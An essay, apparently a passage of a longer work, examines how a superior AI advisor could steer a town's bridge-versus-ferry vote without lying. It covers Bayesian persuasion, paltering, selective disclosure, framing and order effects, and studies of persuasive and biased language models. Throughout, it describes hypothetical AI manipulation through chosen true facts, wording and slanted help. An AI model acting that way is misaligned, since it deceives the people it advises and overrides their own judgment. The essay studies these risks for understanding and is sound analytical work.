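No honest test could give the prosecutor more than 60 convictions. A test can raise or lower a rational judge's estimate of guilt, but on average her estimate must equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts in a share *c* of cases, and only when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, then 0.5 × *c* cannot exceed 0.3, so *c* cannot exceed 0.6.

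The last column of the table is worrying for the town. The prosecutor's test gives the judge real information, since she can be certain that anyone it clears is innocent. But her verdicts are right no more often than they would be without the test, so only the prosecutor benefits from it.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The judge and the prosecutor start with the same estimate of guilt.
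- The prosecutor commits himself to a test before he knows how it will turn out, and he can design it however he likes.
- He can't distort or conceal the result.
- The judge knows how he designed the test, and knows that he designed it to get convictions.
- She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and convicts when the two verdicts look equally good.

Suppose the residents think there is a 30% chance that the bridge would carry enough traffic to be worth building, and they will vote for it if that chance reaches 50%. An oracle that wants the bridge could offer a traffic forecast with the same error rates as the prosecutor's test, explain the method in full and report the result honestly. The residents would then vote for the bridge 60% of the time. An honest oracle wouldn't seek out such a forecast, but it could use one by accident, because a respectable forecasting method may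 well err more often in one direction than the other.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) describes this model as a popular way to formalize nudges, since the prosecutor changes only what the judge believes.

The judge could do better if she could commit to convicting only at 90% certainty. The prosecutor's best test would then lead her to convict the thirty guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, so about 97 of her hundred verdicts would be right. The town might similarly resolve to build the bridge only if the case for it is overwhelming. But this protects the town only from an oracle that wants the bridge, and it would make it easier for an oracle that wanted to keep the ferry to get its way.

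The model's assumptions fit a superior advisor only partly. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how likely guilt is to begin with, and so can't tailor the test as exactly as the original prosecutor can. A superior advisor is more like the original prosecutor, because it can predict what the residents believe before they hear anything. The assumption about commitment fits badly. The prosecutor chooses his test before he knows the result, whereas the oracle already knows what each study would show, and nothing in the model's rules would stop a real advisor from picking the study after it knows the result.

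### Misleading with true statements

An advisor that already has the facts can mislead by choosing which true ones to tell. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It differs from lying because every statement is true, and from lying by omission because the speaker actively misleads instead of only failing to correct a mistaken belief. If a resident asks whether the ferry is reliable, "It has crossed every day since 1911" is a palter when the advisor knows that the engine is about to fail.

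Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants could tell the truth or lie, and the other half could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Although the palter was less profitable than the lie, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Participants also rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie.

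A second experiment tested how paltering affects the listener. Eighty students played landowners negotiating face to face with a buyer, played by a trained research assistant. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. Every buyer planned to develop it commercially, and the students asked about this directly. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

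| Buyer's reply | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted the buyers who had paltered about as much as the honest ones. A town's confidence in its oracle is therefore weak evidence that the oracle isn't paltering. Fear of losing trust may deter human negotiators from paltering, since their victims often find out later. It deters an advisor much less if the town will never know enough to notice. A town that builds the bridge also can't find out how well the ferry would have worked.

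One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for the paltering studies, three of her co-authors say she had no part in collecting the data for these experiments, and the fourth didn't know. The three say she did help collect the data for a pilot survey of executives, about half of whom admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations.

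In another of the experiments, participants judged palters more harshly when they were given in reply to a direct question. An oracle speaks only when asked a question, so all its palters would be of this kind. The same technique can mislead language models. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that models often accept unsupported conclusions from carefully arranged true fragments, though they did not test people.

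A rule against paltering would be stricter than a rule against lying. The oracle would have to avoid leaving false impressions, and a superior advisor can predict which impressions its words will leave. The rule would exclude some of the 120 selections, or at least require the oracle to add something. If the oracle reports three facts for the bridge, and residents infer that most of the evidence favors it, the oracle could correct them by adding that it knows of five facts on each side. Residents would then have no false belief about the balance of the evidence, but they would still know how the bridge would help ambulances and not how it would affect rents, and that may be enough to decide the vote.

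### Treating silence as bad news

The best reply to these worries came in 1981, when two economists argued that a sufficiently suspicious listener can force an advisor who can't lie to reveal everything.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most a hundred apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. If the label gives no number, they should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by mentioning them. If the label reads "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Being vague gains the seller nothing, so they might as well print the true number.

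*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal them but not misreport them. It proves that in equilibrium, where neither he nor the buyer could gain by changing strategy, a rational buyer learns everything that matters to her decision. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave her at least as optimistic as the full truth would. Her estimates are right on average, so if his reports never leave her too pessimistic, they can't leave her too optimistic either.

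The town could try the same approach. If residents know that the oracle wants the bridge and has figures on rents, they should take its silence about rents as a sign that rents would rise sharply. An oracle that foresaw this reaction would do better to give the real figure. The residents' suspicion would thus lead it to inform them fully and honestly, even though it still wanted the bridge.

However, the argument depends on the listener knowing how much the advisor knows. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom in effect lets the buyer check the claim "I have reported everything I know", and leaves aside the case in which the buyer can't tell how many facts the salesman has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a related case in which the seller's tests occasionally give no clear result. A seller who knows that the product is good says so, but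 one who knows that it is bad keeps quiet and looks the same as a seller who couldn't find out. Buyers can therefore no longer treat silence as proof of the worst, and in equilibrium the seller always withholds something.

A small calculation shows how quickly suspicion loses its force. Suppose residents think it equally likely that rents will rise or stay level, and that there is a probability *q* that the oracle has worked out which. An oracle that wants the bridge will speak up only if it knows that rents will stay level. If it says nothing, the chance that rents will rise is

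1 / (2 − *q*).

When residents are sure that the oracle knows (*q* = 1), they can be certain from its silence that rents will rise. If they think it has a 50% chance of knowing, they should put the chance of a rise at 67%. If they think it has a 20% chance of knowing, they should put the chance of a rise at 56%, barely above their original estimate.

Residents can draw conclusions from an advisor's silence about rents only if the subject has occurred to them. This is true even if *q* is close to 1, as it might always be with a superintelligence, since residents would assume that it knows about rents and everything else. Grossman's buyers know that the box contains apples and wonder only how many, but the town may never have considered that a bridge affects rents. A superior advisor knows of more subjects that haven't occurred to the residents than anyone else does, so there will be more silences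 that they can't interpret.

Residents also need to know which option the advisor prefers before they can interpret what it leaves out. If they know it wants the bridge, they can assume that the facts it omits count against the bridge. If it might equally want the ferry, they can't tell whether a missing fact counts for or against the bridge. An honest oracle, which prefers neither, may leave out rents because it had room for only three facts. Its omissions are harder to interpret than an open lobbyist's, and a resident who assumes the worst will misread them.

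Real listeners seem to discount biased advice much less than they should in theory. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. A short message warning some of them that the model was biased against their party reduced its effect on their beliefs by 28%. The remaining effect was fortunate in this case because the model was correcting mistakes, but it suggests that a warning about an oracle's bias would leave much of its influence intact.

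### Telling everything

Communication costs make it hard for an oracle to avoid omission by telling the asker everything. Grossman set these costs aside in his main argument, but he gave a good example of why they matter. A doctor who wanted to explain in detail his contribution to the study of ulcers might have to give the patient four years of medical school. The patient would find the information very valuable if it were free, but not worth the cost of acquiring it. A superintelligence that tried to explain everything it knew about a tidal river would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

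Milgrom showed that if the salesman has *N* facts and the buyer can absorb only *k* of them, there is an equilibrium in which he always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer understands this and assumes that the remaining facts are no better for the product than the worst one she heard. She isn't fooled, but her suspicion can no longer make him disclose the rest. An oracle that wanted the bridge would tell the town meeting its three best facts for the bridge, and the residents would leave without hearing about rents, however sceptical they were.

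A longer answer doesn't necessarily influence the asker less. The best evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people of a set position using one of eight strategies, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

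The most persuasive strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so choosing facts separately for each resident may matter less than it sounds, at least with 2025 methods and models.

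Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When told to rely on information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other strategies, but 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. However, the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An advisor that made only true claims might therefore keep most of this persuasiveness.

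The researchers had told these models to argue for one side. The experiments show how persuasive an answer packed with factual claims can be, but they don't measure how much a neutral answer would change people's views. In a balanced answer, the claims on each side would presumably offset each other to some extent.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI systems were more persuasive because of the number of claims they made. AI systems, again told to persuade, beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited an AI system to roughly human message length and writing speed, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI then tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate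 ones, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

The researchers couldn't determine why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, an oracle that told the town everything would steer it towards whichever option had more facts, however trivial. That would probably be the bridge, since a new structure has more measurable consequences than a ferry that keeps running. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information", unable to work out what matters most.

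A town that wants to limit the force of an answer therefore has reason to keep it short, but a shorter answer leaves more out. As a compromise, the oracle could answer briefly and put everything else in a public archive. The ferry's captain or a rival advisor could then search the archive for what the oracle had omitted. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose, because leaving out a fact is riskier when someone may discover the omission. The archive would help less with facts that nobody thinks to search for.

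### Who decides what is relevant

If the oracle can't tell the town everything, it could tell the residents the most relevant facts, but which of the ten it picks depends on how it measures relevance. If relevance means money, it might report the two facts about total cost and the one about the new engine, and two of those three favour the bridge. If relevance means daily life, it might report the shorter crossing, the rents and the meetings on deck, and two of those three favour the ferry.

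Whether a fact would change the decision is a more principled measure, since there seems little point in using one of three places on a fact that would make no difference. But an oracle that followed it would always argue against the option the town was about to choose. If the town were about to keep the ferry by 52 votes to 48, only a fact in favour of the bridge could change the result. In an evenly divided town the oracle could reverse the result, and after a second consultation it might reverse it again.

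It helps to judge whether questions are relevant before anyone knows the answers. "What would happen to rents?" is relevant if some possible answers would lead the town to build and others to keep the ferry. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't favour either side by selecting that question. The oracle is poorly suited to select questions because it already knows the answers. When it chooses to discuss rents, it is also choosing to report that they will rise.

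The residents are better placed to choose the topics because they know what they care about and don't yet know the answers. They could vote on three topics and have the oracle report what it knows about each, though the rules for such a vote raise problems of their own. But they can't vote for a topic that none of them has thought of. If nobody in the town has seen a bridge turn a fishing village into a suburb, they may choose cost, crossing time and jobs, and the oracle will report fully on all three without mentioning rents.

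The oracle could fill this gap by giving the residents a list of topics, without the answers, before they choose. This would also make its later silences easier to interpret, because the residents would know which subjects it had information on. If it knew only ten facts, it could read the list aloud at the meeting. But an oracle that knows ten thousand consequences of a bridge has to shorten the list or group the topics, and a topic called "effects on housing" will attract fewer votes than one called "whether you could still afford to live here".

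## Wording and order

Once the oracle has chosen its three facts, it still has to word them and decide which comes first. If one fact is that the piers of the bridge have a 90% chance of lasting a century, the oracle could just as truthfully tell the town that they have a 10% chance of failing sooner. Choosing between logically equivalent wordings like these is called framing. It differs from selection, which is the choice of which facts to give. Two sentences differ only in framing if a resident who heard one could work out the other without learning anything new. A resident can work out the 10% from the 90%, but can't work out the effect on rents from the price of steel, so choosing between those last two facts is selection.

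If each of the three facts has a favourable and an unfavourable wording, the oracle can word them in 8 ways and order them in 6, which gives 48 answers with the same content. With 120 possible selections of three facts, there are 5,760 possible answers.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme 400 people would die, and the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

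McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, ran a similar test with 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, who imagined they had lung cancer. Of every hundred people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Some participants saw these survival figures, while others saw how many patients had died by each point.

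| Experiment | Option | Share choosing it when told who lives | Share choosing it when told who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Certain programme | 72% | 22% |
| Disease | Gamble | 28% | 78% |
| Lung cancer | Surgery | 82% | 56% |
| Lung cancer | Radiation | 18% | 44% |

The wording reversed the majority's preference in the disease problem. In the cancer problem it shifted the preferences of 26 people in a hundred, but most still preferred surgery. Physicians were no less susceptible than patients, so the town can't assume that an expert reading the oracle's answer on its behalf would be unaffected by the wording.

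Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters a little less to them than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. If people count lives saved, the certain programme is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth

1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2,

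so they take the certain programme. If they count deaths, the certain programme is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth

2/3 × (−√600) ≈ −16.3,

so they take the gamble. Talk of saving people makes 600 deaths the reference point, while talk of deaths makes it zero.

These choices violate what their later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), calls invariance, the principle that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as descriptions of the same problem. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people see a white circle as round and white even at an angle in dim light, but have no comparable automatic way of converting "10 die" into "90 live".

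The disease result has held up, although the effect is often smaller than it was in 1981. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found an effect roughly half the original size. The size seems to depend partly on how tired the reader is. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had a chatbot give people a version of the disease problem after a conversation on another subject. After a few easy yes-or-no questions, the framing effect was small and not statistically significant, about the size of the gap between 50% and 60%. After a conversation that made people compare and memorize figures, it was closer to the gap between 50% and 83%.

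Their other framing problems gave mixed results. A reminder about sustainability influenced people's choice of transport more after the demanding conversation, but describing a restaurant's distance in minutes instead of miles had no clear effect after either conversation. If the pattern for the disease problem also applies to long answers, an oracle that told the town everything to avoid omitting anything could leave the residents more susceptible to its wording.

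### Reading the wording as a hint

It may be reasonable to react to how a statement is framed. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two sentences can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that the glass was fuller before, although the words don't imply it.

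The inference is easy to work out. Suppose that engineers who favour a bridge mention the 90% chance of lasting, and not the 10% chance of failing, 80% of the time. Engineers who oppose it do so 40% of the time. A resident who thinks an engineer equally likely to be of either kind, and then hears "90%", should put the chance that the engineer favours the bridge at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%.

On this view, some of McNeil's participants may have taken mortality figures as a sign that they ought to worry about the risk of dying.

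The two wordings of the disease problem may also not be strictly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader who takes it to mean *at least* 200 has a good reason to prefer the certain programme. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the effect vanished when he made clear that the numbers were exact. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but still found an effect, so it is unclear how much of the original result comes from the "at least" reading.

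The oracle can steer the town through its wording whether or not the residents' reaction is rational. But Sher and McKenzie's argument creates an extra difficulty for a superior advisor. Residents have spent their lives working out what people mean from their choice of words, and they will do the same with the oracle. They also know that it foresaw the effect of each phrase, so they have more reason than they would with an engineer to think it chose the phrase deliberately. If the oracle mentions a 10% chance of failure only because that sentence was shorter, many of them will take it as a warning.

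The oracle could partly prevent this by announcing a rule in advance, such as always stating the chance of success. If residents believe that it follows the rule whatever it thinks of the bridge, the two probabilities in the calculation become equal, the estimate stays at 50%, and the wording gives no hint. Choosing the wording at random would have the same effect. Neither method would remove the influence of the reference point. If a hospital always quoted survival rates and its patients were like McNeil's participants, 18% of them would choose radiation, compared with 44% if it quoted mortality rates.

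### What comes first

Order matters for longer passages as well as for single sentences. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, with four emphasizing benefits, four emphasizing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary was a one-sided selection from the results, not an equivalent wording of the whole page, but it added no facts to the page and removed none.

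The table gives the average shift towards the summary's stance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs. none | Harm summary vs. none | Benefit summary: top vs. middle | Harm summary: top vs. middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.17 |
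| Intention to act | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.21 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.23 | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |

Both kinds of summary changed attitudes, but only the harm summaries clearly changed intentions and policy views, which are closer to a vote. Placement affected attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

That is mildly reassuring about order, but Xu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more, and a much smaller effect can decide a close vote. If opinion in an evenly divided town followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would raise support from 50% to about 52%.

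Order mattered more when people read one source at a time. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans evaluated four Amazon products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. For each product, they read the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, then the other, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. If the same holds for the town, it would be safer for residents to read the captain's and the engineer's reports before the oracle's answer.

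Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and a ranking of helpfulness isn't quite the same as a report of influence. Still, the result suggests that the town can't learn whether the oracle swayed the vote just by asking the voters.

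### The frame in the question

The asker's wording can also affect the advice. The town could ask "Should we replace the ferry?" or "Should we keep the ferry?", and since the bridge is the only alternative, a yes to one is a no to the other. A consistent advisor would give the same advice either way, but *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their recommendation. At the extreme, a model with this bias would advise the town against both replacing the ferry and keeping it. Human participants didn't show the same pattern, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

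In October 2026, news reports described a related finding that chatbots supported a policy about twice as often when it was already in place. It comes from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%, and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but it also advised against repealing the pause when it already existed.

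Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots advised going ahead with about 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. The models seem to share this lean toward existing plans, since differences between them accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. The researchers found no clear sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

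These pairs differ in more than wording, because whether a policy already exists is a fact about the world. Repealing it may cost money and upset people who rely on it, and a careful human advisor might want stronger reasons for changing something than for leaving it alone. People also tend to favor what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large national sample rated an identical street layout lower when the researchers described it as planned than when they described it as already in place. An oracle with this tendency would reinforce one that the residents probably have already, and the ferry would benefit from both. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that a model's own opinions can also tilt its advice, which is a separate effect.

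A superior advisor would presumably notice that whether to "replace" the ferry and whether to "keep" it are the same question, but it would still have to decide whether to answer in the town's terms. If it begins "Replacing the ferry would cost…", it treats the bridge as a change that needs justifying. If it recasts the question as a choice between two ways of crossing a river, it removes the ferry's advantage, and ferry supporters could fairly complain that nobody asked it to. Keeping the town's wording is easier to defend because the advisor then adds no slant of its own, but it gives considerable power to whoever drafts the question.

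### Giving both frames

The oracle could remedy this by giving both wordings, saying that the piers have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 10% chance of failing sooner. Residents then don't have to do the subtraction, and they can't infer anything from hearing only about the failures. This adds one clause per fact and doesn't require the oracle to know or care how anyone will vote.

Seeing both wordings doesn't always free people from the influence of either. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky report that people gave inconsistent answers to the disease problem even when they answered both versions within a few minutes. After learning of the conflict and rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other, though they also wanted to be consistent. This suggests that reasonable inference from the speaker's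 wording can't fully explain framing, since these people didn't think the wording should matter. But they read two separate problems, and a single answer containing both wordings might work better.

Armstrong and colleagues (2002) tested something closer to the remedy. They gave 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia survival graphs, mortality graphs, or both, and asked whether they would have preventive surgery. People who saw only mortality graphs were less likely to choose surgery than people who saw only survival graphs or both, and they understood the information less well than people who saw both. The remedy therefore seems to help people who would otherwise have seen only the more confusing format. But people who see both may not choose as they would have without any framing, and it isn't clear what that choice would be.

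A fuller presentation helps most when it reveals a plain mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions about money on the same page, and 73% chose a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When the researchers added up the outcomes and showed the two combinations to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. An oracle that noticed the town making a mistake like this should do the addition. The bridge and the ferry are harder to compare because each is better in some respects, and no presentation of the facts will make either one better in every respect.

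A fact can also have more than two frames. McNeil's participants found surgery more attractive when the data came as life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each date, and when the treatments were named instead of unidentified. The oracle could give the cost of the bridge as a total, per household, per crossing or as a share of the town's budget, and the choice would affect how large the cost seemed. If it gave every version of every fact, the answer would soon become long and tiring, and such answers seem to make people more susceptible to wording.

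An oracle that gives both wordings of all three facts must still choose which wording to put first for each fact (8 ways) and how to order the facts (6 ways), so it still has 48 possible answers. Setting the wordings side by side in columns doesn't help much, because people who read English start on the left. These 48 answers probably differ from one another much less than the original 48 did, since residents now see both wordings of every figure, but the order of two clauses could still decide a close vote.

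## Whether an advisor can keep its own opinion out

The wording and order of an answer can tip a close vote even if the advisor has no view about which way the town should go. But an advisor can think one option better without gaining anything from it, as a doctor may think that a patient should have an operation. Suppose the oracle has weighed all it knows about the river and the residents, and believes the town would be better off with the bridge. When the residents ask for help deciding, it could:

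- state its view, as in "I would build the bridge, mainly because of the ambulances";
- keep its view to itself and give the same help it would give if it preferred the ferry;
- let its view tilt the help without saying so, for example by questioning every argument for the ferry and letting weak arguments for the bridge pass.

Slanting the help toward the oracle's own opinion is the hardest of these to defend. The resident mistakes the opinion for the state of the evidence, and so doesn't know to ask for reasons or discount it, as they could if the oracle stated it openly. It is less obvious whether a respectful advisor should state its view or withhold it, and genetic counsellors have argued about this for decades.

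### Non-directive counselling

Genetic counsellors help people decide whether to take a genetic test and what to do about the result, which may include whether to continue a pregnancy. From the late 1960s in the United States, and from the 1980s elsewhere, the profession adopted the ideal of non-directiveness, which holds that counsellors should support patients in reaching a decision without guiding them to an outcome chosen in advance. Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, trace the ideal partly to a wish to break with paternalistic medicine and the eugenics of the early twentieth century. The psychologist Carl Rogers had already contrasted directive counsellors, who define a client's problem and offer solutions, with non-directive ones, who let the client define the problem and the goals.

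Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, checked whether counsellors were nondirective in practice. In transcripts of 131 consultations, they counted the statements in which a counsellor gave advice, evaluated what the client thought or did, or selectively reinforced it. The average consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluations and 1.7 reinforcing statements. None of the 11 counsellors described their style as "not at all" directive, and half of the clients who faced a decision felt that the counsellor had steered them.

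The counsellors' self-descriptions, the clients' impressions and the ratings of the transcripts were unrelated to one another. With only 11 counsellors, the study could have missed a modest link with their self-descriptions. Still, the study gives the town little reason to expect an honest advisor or an attentive asker to notice when the advisor is being directive. Counsellors were also least neutral with clients who were perhaps the least able to push back, since they gave more advice to poorer clients and to those they judged very worried.

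Counting directive statements doesn't distinguish openly stated opinions from slanted facts. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer (2022), in *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, asked 35 Polish clinical geneticists, about a third of the country's specialists, which behaviours they considered directive. While 77% included answering a patient who asks "What would you do if you were in my position, doctor?", only 66% included giving overly optimistic information, and the same share included giving overly pessimistic information. The difference is four people and could be chance. But a third of those surveyed didn't consider such distortions directive, though nearly all of them called nondirectiveness important. A profession that forbids its members to give their opinion openly but tolerates slanted information encourages them to slant what they tell patients.

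Some critics think that no counsellor can keep their own opinion out, because counsellors reveal their opinions through the facts and words they choose and even through their facial expressions. One of the twenty geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed had stopped trying, believing that most parents would read an opinion into the consultation even if the geneticist had none. This geneticist instead stated an opinion immediately and put it in context.

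Other critics think the ideal is wrong even where counsellors can meet it. A patient may experience neutrality as indifference, and one geneticist called a fully non-directive approach "cruel for the patient". According to *‘It’s a nightmare’* (2023), another paper from the same interviews, parents often asked the geneticists what they would do. Some geneticists never answered, and some answered only if the parents seemed very helpless. Others described what other parents had chosen, which avoids stating an opinion but still has some influence.

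Jamal, Schupmann and Berkman (2020) argue in *An ethical framework for genetic counseling in the genomic era* that attempts to move beyond non-directiveness still put the patient's autonomy above other important values. They list six considerations for deciding when a counsellor may recommend something. In *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, an interview for the US National Society of Genetic Counselors, Jamal adds that patients don't have to do what a counsellor recommends.

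Eichinger and colleagues think geneticists should make recommendations when a test will guide treatment, as with inherited cancers. They think geneticists should generally hold back on reproductive decisions, and on tests for diseases that nobody can yet treat, because those decisions depend on the patient's own values. The town's question contains both kinds of issue. The oracle should say plainly that piers will not hold in soft ground, but whether the residents would mind living in a suburb is much more like a reproductive decision, because it depends on what they value.

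An advisor can challenge someone's reasoning without recommending a choice. For *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026), Doheny, Dimond and colleagues observed consultations with 15 people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder that an affected parent has a 50% chance of passing to each child. The counsellors challenged patients to explain why they wanted the genetic test and how they would cope with bad news, without telling them whether to take it. In a letter to one patient, the counsellor suggested that she might consider waiting because her mother had died the year before, although they had never discussed this.

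Challenges like these can help people think, but they are neutral only if the counsellor would challenge the opposite decision equally hard. One of the geneticists in Germany and Switzerland spoke of challenging parents who say no. If a geneticist challenges only parents who refuse a test, those who accept one won't hear the arguments against it, and the consultations will favour testing even if every question is fair.

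### What language models do with their opinions

Researchers can test language models for uneven challenges more easily than human counsellors, because they can put the same question to a model many times and change only which way the user leans. Rohan Pradhan and four colleagues at Amazon did this in *Advising or Convincing?*, published in November 2026. They used 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. There were fifty each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and twenty on how far to trust AI. They wrote two opposing answers to each question and put it to six models in four ways, always in a fresh conversation:

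1. **Forced choice.** The model has to pick a side. Its picks over six attempts establish its own position.
2. **Advocacy.** The user asks for the strongest argument for one side.
3. **Hypothetical.** The user has been asked the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
4. **Advice.** The user faces the decision personally, leans towards one side and wants the same help.

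Two other language models scored how far each reply favoured one side, on a scale from −4 to +4. In the analysis, a positive score means that the reply favours the side the model had picked when forced to choose. Let *s* be the score when the user leans the model's way and *t* the score when the user leans the other way. Then

own influence = (*s* + *t*) / 2,

ask influence = (*s* − *t*) / 2.

If a model always backs the user, it scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that always backs its own side scores +4 both times, for an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. When users asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether it was acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands, it opposed standing whichever way they leaned. It scored 3.5 and 4.0, so its own influence was 3.75 and its ask influence was −0.25.

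Companies usually test a model's even-handedness by asking it to argue for each side and comparing the results. All six models passed such a test. Their average ask influence in the advocacy condition was 3.87 out of 4, and their own positions had almost no effect on their arguments. But when users wanted help deciding the same questions, every model's answers shifted towards its own position. A model's ability to argue either side well is therefore poor evidence that it will be even-handed when helping someone decide.

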